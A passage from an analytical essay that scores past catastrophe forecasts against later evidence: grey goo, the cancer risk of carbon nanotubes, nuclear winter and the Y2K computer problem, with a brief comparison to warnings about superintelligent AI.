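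Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that fear of runaway machines had hampered public debate and distracted people from serious issues such as strategic competition. In a comment on a journal article, Drexler called the scenarios "popular fantasies" that had grown out of several quite different statements in the 1986 book, about ideas that were obsolete within a few years. That understates his own part, because the 1986 book did describe replicators destroying the biosphere within days, and readers such as Joy did not have to embellish it much. However, Drexler also published a technical argument against his own best-known warning, which few forecasters of doom do.

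### What conference participants believed in 2008

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute surveyed the participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008. They asked for each person's best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report these median answers, among others:

| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
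|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Participants considered nanotechnology weapons as likely as AI to cause extinction, and two and a half times as likely to kill a million people. They also rated nanotechnology weapons ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to end humanity, in line with Phoenix and Drexler's view. The programme included a talk by Phoenix on the effects of molecular manufacturing.

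The survey is weak evidence of what experts in general believed. It was informal, its respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophe, and Sandberg and Bostrom do not state how many people answered. They left out blank answers, but some respondents may have left a blank to mean zero, in which case the published medians are too high. They also warn of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger a higher probability when a questionnaire splits it into separate items.

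Even so, the survey shows which dangers a group of unusually interested people took seriously. Its forecasts run to 2100, so most of the forecast period remains. But someone who divided a budget in 2008 in proportion to the survey's extinction estimates would have given nanotechnology weapons as much as AI and five times as much as nuclear war.

### The fibres that were already on sale

Carbon nanotubes are hollow cylinders of carbon atoms that manufacturers value for their strength and electrical properties. Some multi-walled nanotubes, which consist of several cylinders one inside another, are long, thin and stiff, like asbestos fibres. Asbestos causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs, and warnings about it were ignored. In 1972 the researcher Mearl Stanton proposed that durable fibres cause cancer "simply because they are fibers", whatever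 their chemistry. His rule implied that a new material of the same shape was suspect before anyone had tested it.

In 2008 two groups published tests on mice. Craig Poland and colleagues in Edinburgh injected small amounts of nanotubes (two long samples and two short) or asbestos fibres (long or short) into the abdominal cavity, whose lining resembles the one around the lungs. They later washed out the cavity to look for signs of damage. National Geographic's *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos* reports that long fibres of both materials caused strong inflammation and granulomas, which are clumps of immune cells that form scar-like lesions. These changes can come before mesothelioma, but the experiment did not show cancer. According to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Carbon Nanotubes That Look Like Asbestos, Behave Like Asbestos*, the Royal Society had foreseen the result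 in 2004.

The other group, led by Atsuya Takagi in Japan, did find cancer. It used mice with only one working copy of p53, a gen​e that suppresses tumours, so any cancers would appear quickly. According to a 2025 review of the carcinogenic potential of multi-walled nanotubes by Ahmed, Naiki-Ito and colleagues, 14 of 16 mice injected with a stiff nanotube called MWCNT-7 developed mesothelioma, as did 14 of 18 given asbestos. None of the mice given fullerenes, which are ball-shaped carbon molecules, did. Critics objected that 3 milligrams was an enormous dose for a mouse. Takagi's group repeated the test in 2012 with a thousandth of that dose, and 5 of 20 mice still developed mesothelioma.

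In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified MWCNT-7 as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". It judged the evidence on all other carbon nanotubes too weak to classify them. IARC published the full assessment in *Some Nanomaterials and Some Fibres* (2017). The classification addresses hazard, which is whether a material can cause cancer, and doesn't estimate the risk to a worker who breathes in a little of it. Injection into the abdomen is a poor guide to that risk because it bypasses the nose, the airways and the lungs' means of clearing dust.

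Inhalation tests are closer to what happens in a factory, but they are slow and expensive. Maeno, Hojo and colleagues reported in *Dose–Response Relationships for Lung Tumor and Pleural Mesothelioma Induction* (2026) that researchers had published only one two-year inhalation test by August 2026. In that test, MWCNT-7 caused lung tumours in rats but no mesothelioma. Maeno and colleagues instead put the material directly into rats' windpipes once a week for 13 weeks and followed the animals for another 91 weeks. Both cancers became more common as the dose rose, but the lowest dose caused no significant increase in either.

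The comparison with asbestos has therefore proved only partly right, but regulators have relied on it. Since 2024 the European Union has required a cancer label on nanotubes at least 30 nanometres thick and more than 5 micrometres long. *Impact of carbon-based fibers morphologies on their carcinogenic potential*, a rat study from February 2026, supports a similar thickness limit for multi-walled tubes, because it found that asbestos-like effects are unlikely below 20 to 30 nanometres. But the rats in that study had the fibres injected into their abdomens. Other researchers put thin, tangled nanotubes into rats' lungs and found lung tumours two years later, which is why Ahmed and colleagues want a reassessment. A rule based on the asbestos mechanism may leave out materials that cause cancer in some other way. NIA, a trade association for the nanotechnology industry, wants any further European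 restrictions limited to fibres that people could realistically breathe deep into their lungs.

Nobody yet knows how many people, if any, will fall ill. Manufacturers produced more than 14,400 tonnes of carbon nanotubes in 2022, and mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure to asbestos, so today's workers could seem healthy even if the risk were substantial. Kanno (2025) observes in *Carcinogenicity assessment* that early research on a new material consists mostly of short studies, and chronic effects become known much later. The warning was still useful because it named a material that people could handle, and laboratories tested it within four years of the Royal Society's report.

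### Wrong, premature or untested?

Grey goo is harder to score because it combines several claims: that somebody will build assemblers, that somebody will then make a version that can live in the wild, and that this version will outcompete living things. Joy's date for the breakthrough has passed without assemblers, so his timing was wrong. Phoenix and Drexler gave good reasons to doubt that manufacturers would want a free-living version. Nobody has tested whether one would destroy the biosphere, and nobody could do so safely.

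The forecasts will have been premature if assemblers arrive later, but that defence weakens the longer assemblers fail to appear. Suppose that in 2000 a planner thought it equally likely that assemblers were a fairly easy problem, with an 80% chance of a solution within 20 years, or a very hard one, with a 5% chance. The overall chance of assemblers by 2020 was then 42.5%. When none had been built by 2020, the planner should have lowered the probability that the problem was easy from 50% to about 17%. If the same odds apply to the following 20 years, the chance of assemblers by 2040 is about 18%.

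Suppose the planner also believed that assemblers, once built, would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. The failure to build them is no reason to change that estimate. But because assemblers now seem less likely to be built, the total chance that they cause a catastrophe within the next 20 years falls from about 4.3% to 1.8%. The planner should move money elsewhere without concluding that assemblers would be harmless.

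Grey goo does not look like a self-defeating forecast either. Governments did not ban assemblers, and Joy's call for relinquishment did not halt nanotechnology. The Royal Society's annex suggests that nobody built assemblers because scientists did not know how and few were trying.

### The comparison with AI

Sceptics of AI warnings can argue from this history that if people who fear AI were equally afraid of machines that were never built, their fear of AI deserves less weight. Joy warned of assemblers and intelligent robots in the same essay, partly because both could copy themselves. The Oxford participants gave nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI the same 5% chance of causing extinction. This argument applies more directly to AI warnings than the general one from failed predictions of doom, because it concerns some of the same people using the same methods.

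The usual reply is that AI systems already exist. Joy thought that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, and that forecast has held up far better than the one about assemblers. Researchers can also examine working AI systems and test individual steps of a threat model, which nobody could do with an assembler. The NIH team ran this kind of test when it fed altered bacteria to mice.

The reply rebuts the claim that AI warnings concern imaginary machines, but it does not show that the machines will cause a catastrophe. Recombinant bacteria also existed, in thousands of laboratories, and the epidemic that scientists feared never happened. The risk in the Oxford survey also depended on AI being superintelligent, not just on AI existing.

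A planner in 2008 could have told the two dangers apart to some extent by asking whether anyone was building early working versions. Companies were already selling products that used AI, while assemblers existed only as designs and calculations. This test helps planners decide what to fund first, but it can fail badly when a discovery comes suddenly. A planner who used it in 1937 would have dismissed the atomic bomb, a year before chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom and eight years before Hiroshima.

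## Nuclear winter: a danger found late and still untested

Nuclear winter is the cold and darkness that might follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities rose high into the atmosphere and blocked sunlight. Nobody calculated how the smoke from a large nuclear war would affect the world's sunlight until 1982, 37 years after Hiroshima burned.

Scientists had examined many other effects in the meantime. Physicists on the wartime bomb project asked whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and radioactive fallout became a public concern after hydrogen bomb tests such as Castle Bravo in 1954. In the 1970s researchers calculated that nitrogen oxides from nuclear fireballs could damage the ozone layer. The American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022), a history of the subject, describes an unpublicized 1956 study in which the US Weather Bureau thought it conceivable that dust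 from a nuclear war could start an ice age. In 1975 a National Academy of Sciences panel compared the dust and smoke from a war to those of a large volcanic eruption and concluded that the effects "would probably lie within normal global climatic variability".

### Why specialists missed the smoke

The atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks came upon the problem of smoke from a nuclear war while working on ozone. The environmental journal *Ambio* had asked Crutzen to write about the atmosphere for a special issue on nuclear war. According to *Nuclear winter* (Martin 1988), a study of the politics of the debate, their model showed no great loss of ozone, because armies had replaced their largest warheads with smaller ones that would send less nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere. They then happened to think about fires; Crutzen had recently collected smoke from burning forests in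 Brazil.

"The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon", a 1982 paper by Paul Crutzen and John Birks, assumed that a war would burn a million square kilometres of forest. They estimated that 200 to 400 million tonnes of particles would spread over half of the Northern Hemisphere and cut noon sunlight in summer by a factor of 2 to 150. They suggested that cities might produce even more smoke, but did not calculate how far temperatures would fall.

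A few reports in the mid-1960s had mentioned that smoke from a nuclear war might affect the climate (Levi and Rothman, 1985), so nuclear winter was not a complete surprise in the sense used here. But nobody had estimated the amount of smoke, so the 1975 panel had no figure to weigh against its comparison with volcanoes.

One reason for the delay is that few people had the combined knowledge of weapons, fires, smoke and climate that the calculation needed. Martin adds that military researchers cared most about the immediate effects that decide battles. People may also have seen little need to look for further effects, since blast, fire, fallout and possible ozone loss "always seemed horrible enough", as Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter* puts it.

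The record of nuclear tests was also falsely reassuring. Governments had exploded hundreds of megatons in the open air without any noticeable change in climate (a megaton is the explosive power of a million tonnes of TNT). But Sagan (1983) explains in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* that these explosions were spread over many years and took place over deserts, atolls and tundra, where there was almost nothing to burn. The tests therefore provided evidence about fallout but little about fire, much as feeding weakened bacteria to mice could not show that a hardy strain was safe.

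### From explosion to failed harvest

Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, divide the process into steps. With crops added, the chain is as follows:

1. Targets: weapons explode over or near cities, which contain far more to burn than the land around most missile silos.
2. Fuel: heat and blast start fires. Collapsed buildings may feed the flames or smother them.
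3. Soot: a few percent of the burned material becomes smoke. Part of the smoke is soot, or black carbon, which strongly absorbs sunlight.
4. Lofting: the fire's heat carries the smoke upward. In a firestorm, winds blow inward from all sides and feed one strong rising column, which may reach the stratosphere, about 13 kilometres up. Sunlight can then warm the soot and lift it further.
5. Time aloft: rain removes smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but smoke in the stratosphere can stay for years.
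6. Cooling: the soot stops sunlight from reaching the ground but lets most of the Earth's heat escape to space.
7. Crops: cold, dim light and reduced rainfall cut harvests. Sagan wrote that cooling of just 1°C would nearly eliminate wheat growing in Canada.

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, quantified most of these steps. Sagan (1983) wrote in *Parade* magazine that some of them had studied dust on Mars and then volcanic dust on Earth. The main case in their paper, *Nuclear winter*, was a war of 5,000 megatons, with about a fifth of the explosive power aimed at cities and industry.

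To estimate the smoke from the outer parts of cities, they assumed that fires would burn 228,000 square kilometres and consume 15 kilograms of fuel per square metre, that 4.5% of the burned fuel would become fine smoke, and that 75% of the smoke would escape immediate rain. Multiplying these figures gives 115 million tonnes. City centres and forests bring the total to about 210 million tonnes. *Atmospheric Effects From Post-Nuclear Fires* (Crutzen, Galbally and Bruhl, 1984) also estimated more than 100 million tonnes of black smoke.

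Spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, 210 million tonnes of smoke is about 0.8 grams per square metre. TTAPS assumed that each gram would absorb the light falling on about 2 square metres. Multiplying the two gives an absorption optical depth, a measure of how strongly the smoke absorbs light, of about 1.6. Absorption alone would leave e^−1.6, or about 20%, of the sunlight from directly overhead. Scattering and the slant of the sun's rays would reduce this further, and TTAPS calculated average light levels of a few percent of normal. The relationship is exponential, so by the same simple formula half as much smoke would leave 45% of the light, and twice as much would leave only 4%.

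In the model's main case, land temperatures fell to about −23°C within weeks, roughly 35°C below normal. But the model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column over a planet without oceans, and assumed that smoke spread instantly and evenly. The group estimated separately that oceans would make the drop about 30% smaller in the middle of continents and 70% smaller near coasts.

TTAPS also reported that a war of only 100 megatons could bring freezing temperatures for months. Levi and Rothman found that this result depended on unusual assumptions. A thousand bombs would all have to hit dense city centres, and for this case TTAPS had raised several of its smoke assumptions, which together increased the estimate nearly tenfold. Sagan nevertheless wrote of a rough threshold for climatic catastrophe and wanted the world's arsenals cut below it, to between 500 and 2,000 warheads. Later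 researchers rejected or qualified the idea of a sharp threshold.

### Milder winters, with smoke that lasts longer

Three-dimensional models soon added oceans, winds and seasons. In a model at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, smoke spread from a few points instead of covering the hemisphere from the start. In a simulated July, the smoke cooled the land beneath it by 30 to 35°C but left large areas almost unaffected at first. With a tenth of the smoke, only a few places cooled by a few degrees. Studies published in 1985 and 1986 put the temperature drop at 10 to 20°C. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had worked on some of the early models, suggested that "nuclear autumn" described the effect better than "nuclear winter".

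The new models made only some parts of the forecast milder. In one simulation of a July war, sunlight heated the smoke and lifted some of it above the rain, to between 15 and 25 kilometres. After three weeks, ten times as much smoke remained as in a simulation without this effect. Autumn-like temperatures in July could still ruin a harvest, and Thompson and Schneider did not accept that their results refuted the basic warning.

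Biologists working with Sagan had gone further and raised the possibility of human extinction. Martin criticizes them for mentioning it only in their summary and conclusion, without explaining how everyone would die. They did not consider a place such as Tasmania, a Southern Hemisphere island with hydroelectric power, many sheep and a modest population.

### The Kuwait oil fires as a partial test

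In January 1991, Sagan and Turco warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in much of South Asia. The retreating Iraqi army set 610 wells, storage tanks and refineries alight the next month. Two research aircraft flew through the smoke in May and June, and *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (Hobbs and Radke, 1992) reported the measurements.

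Near the Gulf, the smoke blocked sunlight and cooled the surface, as the theory predicted. Its thickest parts let through only about 10% of the sunlight, and Bahrain, about 400 kilometres from the fires, had its coldest May in 35 years, about 4°C below normal. But even 1,600 kilometres downwind, the aircraft never found smoke above about 6 kilometres, well below the stratosphere, which began at about 13 kilometres, and farming in South Asia was not disrupted.

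The fires were not intense enough to push the smoke through stable layers of air, so it stayed low and spread sideways. Other scientists had correctly predicted this in *Nature* that spring. Sunlight heated the smoke strongly, which should have made it rise, but it rose only a little. The particles also attracted water, so clouds and rain would have removed them within days.

The fires also produced less soot than expected. In the combined plumes, soot amounted to 0.3 to 0.6% of the fuel burned. Turco and colleagues had assumed 3 to 10% for burning petroleum in their latest nuclear winter calculations. Hobbs and Radke noted that burning pools of oil were a better comparison for a nuclear attack, but two such pools yielded only 1.6% and 2.8%.

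Sagan and Turco were therefore wrong about lofting in Kuwait, which should reduce confidence in their judgement of that step. But the Kuwait fires were a poor test of what would happen above a burning city. They emitted about 12,000 tonnes of particles a day, and at that rate would have taken 48 years to match the smoke in the main TTAPS case. They were also scattered across oil fields, whereas in a firestorm many fires merge into one column. Levi and Rothman cite an estimate that the plume over Hamburg in 1943 reached 13 kilometres. However, firestorms formed in only about 5% of the incendiary raids of the Second World War.

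Large forest fires have since provided better evidence about smoke that starts higher. In August 2017, fires in western Canada sent smoke to about 12 kilometres. Pengfei Yu and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that the smoke, though only about 2% black carbon, rose to 23 kilometres within two months as sunlight heated it, and that satellites could detect it for more than eight months. Soot can therefore lift smoke deep into the stratosphere if the fire first carries it high enough. But the smoke disappeared faster than a standard model predicted, apparently because chemical reactions destroyed its organic particles. Forest fires are also a poor guide to how much soot a modern city would produce if it burned.

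### Smaller wars and the Los Alamos result

Research nearly stopped after the Cold War and resumed in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock and colleagues considered a war between India and Pakistan. They assumed that 100 bombs of 15 kilotons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, would each burn 13 square kilometres of a crowded city. In their climate model, 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere cooled the world by an average of 1.25°C and cut rainfall by about 10%. The effects lasted roughly ten years.

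The same researchers also modelled much larger amounts of smoke, such as a war between the United States and Russia might produce. In their simulations, the world cooled by 7 to 8°C for years and was still 4°C colder after a decade. The TTAPS calculation covered only 300 days. Its estimate of the worst cold now looks too severe, but in the newer models the cold lasts much longer than TTAPS showed.

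In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, another weapons laboratory, modelled the fires of an India-Pakistan war in more detail and found no nuclear winter. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 kilometres in their simulation, less than a twentieth of the 5 million tonnes assumed in 2007. When the team put 5 million tonnes directly into the stratosphere, their model showed cooling of up to 2°C. The two groups therefore largely agreed on how high-altitude soot affects the climate but disagreed on how much soot would rise that high.

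Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the fire simulated at Los Alamos was not typical of the mass fires likely in crowded Indian and Pakistani cities. The Los Alamos team had based its fuel estimate on an American suburb. In a 2020 Livermore study, the smoke rose higher and cooled the climate more than in the Los Alamos simulation, but the effects did not last as long as in earlier work by Robock's colleagues.

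### How uncertainty builds up along the chain

The US Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025. The committee ran no models of its own and did not cover fallout. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. It found that every step from the choice of targets to the effects on society adds to the total uncertainty. It considered the uncertainty relatively large for fires and their smoke, and for the effects that depend on human behaviour.

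Forty years earlier, Levi and Rothman had shown how quickly such uncertainty multiplies. These are their ranges for fires in the outer parts of cities:

| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned (thousand km²) | 57 | 228 | 4 |
| Fuel burned (kg per m²) | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Share that becomes fine smoke | 1% | 4% | 4 |
| Share left after immediate rain | 50% | 100% | 2 |
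| Smoke (million tonnes) | 3 | 365 | 128 |

The highest value for each factor is at most four times the lowest, but the highest product of all the factors is 128 times the lowest. The factors are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. Levi and Rothman allowed for this by treating all values within each range as equally likely, and put the total from all fires at 4 to 318 million tonnes. Their optical depths ranged from nearly zero, which would leave almost full sunlight, to 4.8, which would leave less than 1% of it. These ranges do not include uncertainty about lofting, climate or crops.

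They assume that errors in the different factors are independent and partly cancel. This is wrong if one mistaken assumption affects several steps. For example, if modern cities burn much less readily than Hiroshima did, a model based on Hiroshima may overstate the burned area, the fuel and the smoke's height. Uncertainty can also matter less at the extremes, because once smoke is thick enough to destroy a harvest, doubling it changes little.

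The committee recommended that researchers run different models on the same scenarios to find where the results diverge. It did not choose between the rival studies or rank its recommendations. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, calls the report comprehensive but circumspect and argues that the dispute divides scientists by institution: those at universities and civilian agencies usually find severe effects, while those at weapons laboratories stress uncertainty and do not work with their civilian colleagues. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

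Ross's pattern has important exceptions. A 1983 Livermore study, since published by the National Security Archive, found that a nuclear exchange could "dramatically affect the atmosphere's temperature", and the 2020 Livermore result was not reassuring either. Institutional interests may explain which questions people ask, but measuring how cities burn would do more to settle the question of nuclear winter.

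Martin noticed in 1988 that the two sides were trying to prove different things. Supporters of the warning wanted to show that the worst cases were possible, while critics wanted to establish the most likely outcome. Both sides can be correct, and a planner needs both estimates because even an unlikely famine can justify precautions.

### Scoring an untested forecast

| Question | Forecast, 1983 | Evidence by 2026 | Score |
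|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Cold, darkness and famine far from the fighting | No nuclear war; models agree on cooling if enough soot rises | Plausible but untested |
| Mechanism | Soot from burning cities blocks sunlight | Kuwait confirmed local cooling, and forest fires confirmed lofting; city fires remain disputed | Partly supported |
| Size | Land about 35°C colder in the main case | Later models show less extreme cold over a longer period | Peak probably too high, duration too short |
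| Timing | Within weeks of a war | No war to test it | Untested |
| Effect of action | Smaller arsenals would prevent it | Arsenals shrank, mainly for other reasons | Unclear |

The forecast was conditional on a large nuclear war, so the absence of a nuclear winter does not make it a false alarm. There is also no good evidence that it was self-defeating. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that the warning significantly influenced arms cuts. Governments used the warning to support policies they already favoured. President Reagan cited it in favour of missile defence, and Soviet officials cited it when urging the United States to accept their arms control proposals.

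The late discovery matters for planning whichever model proves right. A government that prepared in 1975 for the dangers on the Academy's list might have built fallout shelters, which are little help to people who run out of food a year later. Food reserves would have helped in a famine nobody had yet predicted, or after a large volcanic eruption. Preventing nuclear war would have protected people from nuclear winter as well as the listed effects. Sagan named four environmental effects in 1983 and added that there might be others "about which we are still ignorant".

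## The year 2000 computer problem: a dated forecast and a natural experiment

The year 2000 problem (Y2K, or the millennium bug) was a fault in the way computers stored dates. Many people expected it to disrupt power, banking and transport on 1 January 2000. Unlike the forecast of nuclear winter, this forecast gave a specific date, so it could be checked when that date arrived. Countries and companies had prepared to very different degrees, which created a natural experiment, a comparison that arises from circumstances instead of a researcher's design. Little went seriously wrong anywhere, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or most of the money spent on them was wasted.

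### Two digits for the year

Programmers in the 1960s stored years as two digits, writing 1968 as 68, because computer memory cost about $1 per byte (roughly one character). They assumed their programs would be out of use long before 2000, but many stayed in use, and newer programs kept the format so that they could exchange data with the old ones.

The fault appeared when a program that stored years as two digits compared dates on either side of 2000. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem used the example of the seven years from July 1998 to July 2005 in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999). The program would subtract 98 from 5 and get −93, or 93 if it dropped the minus sign. On a $10,000 loan at 5% simple interest, 93 years of interest come to $46,500, instead of $3,500 for seven. Other programs would read a credit card's expiry date of 2000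 as 1900 and reject the card, or would stop running.

Programmers could rewrite a program to use four-digit years. The Conversation explains that where there was too little memory for that, they could have the program treat 00 to 50 as years in the 2000s and 51 to 99 as years in the 1900s.

Embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts, pipelines and medical devices, caused more fear because owners often couldn't find them or change their programs. The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, a study of the US Air Force's preparations, explains this fear as a chain of small probabilities. A chip had to contain a built-in date, the date had to have the fault, the chip's job had to depend on the century, and its failure had to disrupt something critical. A sprinkler, for example, may need to know the day of the week but not the century. If only a tenth of the remaining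 chips passed each step, one chip in 10,000 would cause a serious failure, but 100 million chips would still produce 10,000 such failures in unknown places.

People also feared cascades, in which one failure causes others. Telephone companies need electricity and power companies need telephones, so each could bring down the other. At midnight on New Year's Eve 1996, all 660 process-control computers at an aluminium smelter in New Zealand stopped. A plant in Tasmania shut down two hours later, at its own midnight. The incident showed that a date error could stop many machines at the same moment, although the change from 99 to 00 could not have caused it, since that was still three years away.

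### What people forecast

The most extreme forecasters expected the collapse of technological society, and some people stored bottled water and canned food. The Senate committee rejected that view in February 1999. It did not expect a long nationwide blackout, and it assured readers that "Planes will not fall out of the sky". It expected some disruptions, possibly significant, and worse trouble abroad. But it admitted that it could not predict what would happen, because the data did not exist.

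The most specific forecasts came from the Gartner Group, a consulting firm that sold advice on the problem and had surveyed 15,000 companies in 87 countries. It predicted that 30 to 50% of all companies would have at least one "mission-critical" failure, meaning one that shut down operations, endangered health, or lost the company considerable revenue or many customers. It expected 15% of American companies to have one, and recovery to cost between $20,000 and $3.5 million. A witness from an association of small businesses warned the Senate committee that more than 330,000 American firms might have to close until they fixed the problem.

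Gartner's figures imply an expected loss per American company of between $3,000 (15% of $20,000) and $525,000 (15% of $3.5 million), excluding the cost of any lawsuits. Even someone who believed the forecast therefore had reason to spend a lot on some companies and very little on others.

### What it cost and what broke

The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the problem. Worldwide estimates ran as high as $500 billion. Nobody agreed on what to count, partly because many organizations bought new equipment that they would have needed soon anyway.

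The Senate Special Committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), lists hundreds of faults. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. A bank's error delayed by one day $50 million in payments from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. A ground station for American spy satellites failed, and a registry office in England recorded new births as having occurred in 1900. Some repairs caused faults of their own. In Manatee County, Florida, they garbled the utility bills of 20,000 customers. The committee could not verify every incident or show that the date problem had caused each one, but it found no serious disruption in any country.

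The table lists Gartner's forecasts alongside some of the reported problems. The progress scores are from late 1998, when the computer scientist Howard Rubin estimated how far each country's repairs had advanced. A score of 1.00 meant a country was on schedule.

| Country | Companies expected to have a mission-critical failure | Progress score | Some reported problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15% | 0.87 | Medicare payments one day late |
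| United Kingdom | 15% | 0.85 | Computer failures at about 5% of private firms |
| France | 33% | 0.84 | Malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses |
| Italy | 33% | 0.79 | A court in Bari lost its 1999 data |
| Russia | 66% | 0.83 | 8,900 people lost heating when a boiler pump failed |

In Britain and France, the share of firms reporting any malfunction was less than half the share that Gartner had expected to have a serious one.

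### The places that did little

Before 2000, the Australian economist John Quiggin wrote newspaper articles doubting the danger. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he reports that Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999 and that Italy repaired only critical systems. Eastern European countries did almost nothing. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw embassy staff from some unprepared countries. None of these countries suffered serious disruption.

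The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations to coordinate Y2K work, compared spending in 50 countries after adjusting for the number of automated systems in each. Its index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, with no clear difference in results.

Many small firms in well-prepared countries also did nothing. In one survey, more than 40% of American small businesses planned no action. The predicted wave of closures never came, although small firms had little reason to report faults they fixed quickly.

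There is more doubt about how much each country had prepared than about how little it suffered. Gartner placed Russia in its worst group, but Rubin's score put it close to the United States. If Rubin was right, Russia is a poor example of a country that did nothing to prepare.

### The case for "fix on failure"

To fix on failure is to wait until a program goes wrong and then repair it, which is how organizations deal with most software faults. Quiggin argues that this would have been enough for most systems:

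1. Software has always had faults, and organizations know how to work around them. Where failure is intolerable, engineers add backups or make equipment fail safely. For example, the barriers at a level crossing drop shut when the power fails.
2. Date calculations are especially prone to error. Leap years must have caused many errors since the 1960s, but none serious enough to attract attention.
3. Embedded chips were unlikely to depend on the correct date, because replacing a battery would reset the clock and make such a device fail at once.
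4. Failures would be spread over time. Accounting programs look ahead, and many organizations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. Gartner itself expected 35% of failures in 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% during the rest of 2000.
5. On those figures, 2000 would bring about twice as many failures as 1999 (65 divided by 35 is 1.86). Nobody reported a critical system failing in 1999, even though some organizations were poorly prepared. Twice zero is zero, so the best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

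The fifth step, the most original, uses the alarmists' own numbers. But zero reported failures is also consistent with a small positive rate. If the expected number of failures for 1999 had been three, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, and the expected number for 2000 would have been between five and six. A handful of critical failures worldwide would have been far from the disaster people feared, so this correction only slightly weakens Quiggin's conclusion.

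A more serious objection is that the systems tested in 1999 may not have resembled those still to be tested. An accounting program may process dates in 2000 well before the year begins, but a control system that reads only the current date first processes them at midnight on 31 December. Quiggin's argument for control systems therefore depends on the third step, which turned out to be largely correct. According to the Senate committee's final report, tests in late 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001% for embedded chips, which made the 2 to 3% projected a year earlier at least 2,000 times too high.

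The evidence from 1999 also came too late to affect earlier spending. Quiggin considers it sufficient early that year and decisive by mid-year, so it is a strong argument against the last rush of checking but a weaker one against work done in 1997.

Looking back 25 years later, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that the advice to wait and fix systems when they failed did not apply to mission-critical systems that needed exact timing. A reader who had written software for medical laboratories replied that his team had found faults affecting pathology tests for millions of patients. Samples spoil and some tests are urgent, so if many instruments had failed together, even quick repairs would have left a harmful backlog. Fixing on failure works best when faults arrive one at a time and delays do little damage.

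### The case for the repairs

The Senate committee concluded that the effort was justified. Supporters of that conclusion can point to the faults that people found. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) reports that the Ministry of Defence identified more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical. Of these systems, 35% needed fixing and 18% needed major work. The Inland Revenue, Britain's tax authority, spent £30 million on the problem, and a failure of its systems might have cost ten times as much. On those figures, the spending was worthwhile if the chance of such a failure would otherwise have been above 10%.

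Defenders also say that countries hid their problems. Thirty-two governments, including those of Australia, Germany and Britain, listed no incidents on an official international website, although reliable news services had reported some. According to Deseret News, Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, told the Senate that people abroad had been embarrassed and that some had later denied real faults. Concealment can explain the lack of reports of wrong bills and crashed office computers, but not of national blackouts or failed banking systems, which nobody could have hidden.

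A third argument is that other countries depended less on computers. The United States had about a quarter of the world's computer assets, and its systems were more interconnected. Quiggin accepts this argument for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that the countries with the oldest software should have suffered most, because old programs were the most likely to store years as two digits.

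The best explanation for why so little went wrong abroad is that unprepared countries benefited from work done elsewhere. Software companies distributed corrected versions of their products worldwide, and multinational companies repaired their foreign operations and pressed local suppliers to do the same. Late starters also did more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders noticed. Some set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem, and others put extra staff on duty or switched to manual operation.

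Late repairs were also much cheaper. In 1996, repairing a line of code in a large business program cost $1 to $2. By the end, automatic tools had cut this to a few cents. At three cents a line, a late starter paid one-fiftieth of what an early starter paid at $1.50. If most Swedish work was early and most Bulgarian work late, falling prices could account for much of the gap between the two countries, at least for programs of this kind.

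Quiggin replies that if Italy could rely on other countries' work, Australia should have done the same. That is good advice for a single country, but not every country could have followed it, because somebody had to develop the tools and find out which equipment was safe. The Cooperation Center notes that the countries that started early were those that depended most on technology and could not risk waiting.

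### Telling the two accounts apart

Comparing whole countries cannot settle the dispute, because a country that did nothing may still have been running repaired software. Comparing users of the same program who did and didn't install the correction would be more informative. The Senate's final report contains a few examples. Merchants who had not installed a free update to CyberCash, a payment program, charged some customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland lost access to its accounts because it had not updated its accounting program. These cases confirm that the faults were real, but neither was a disaster.

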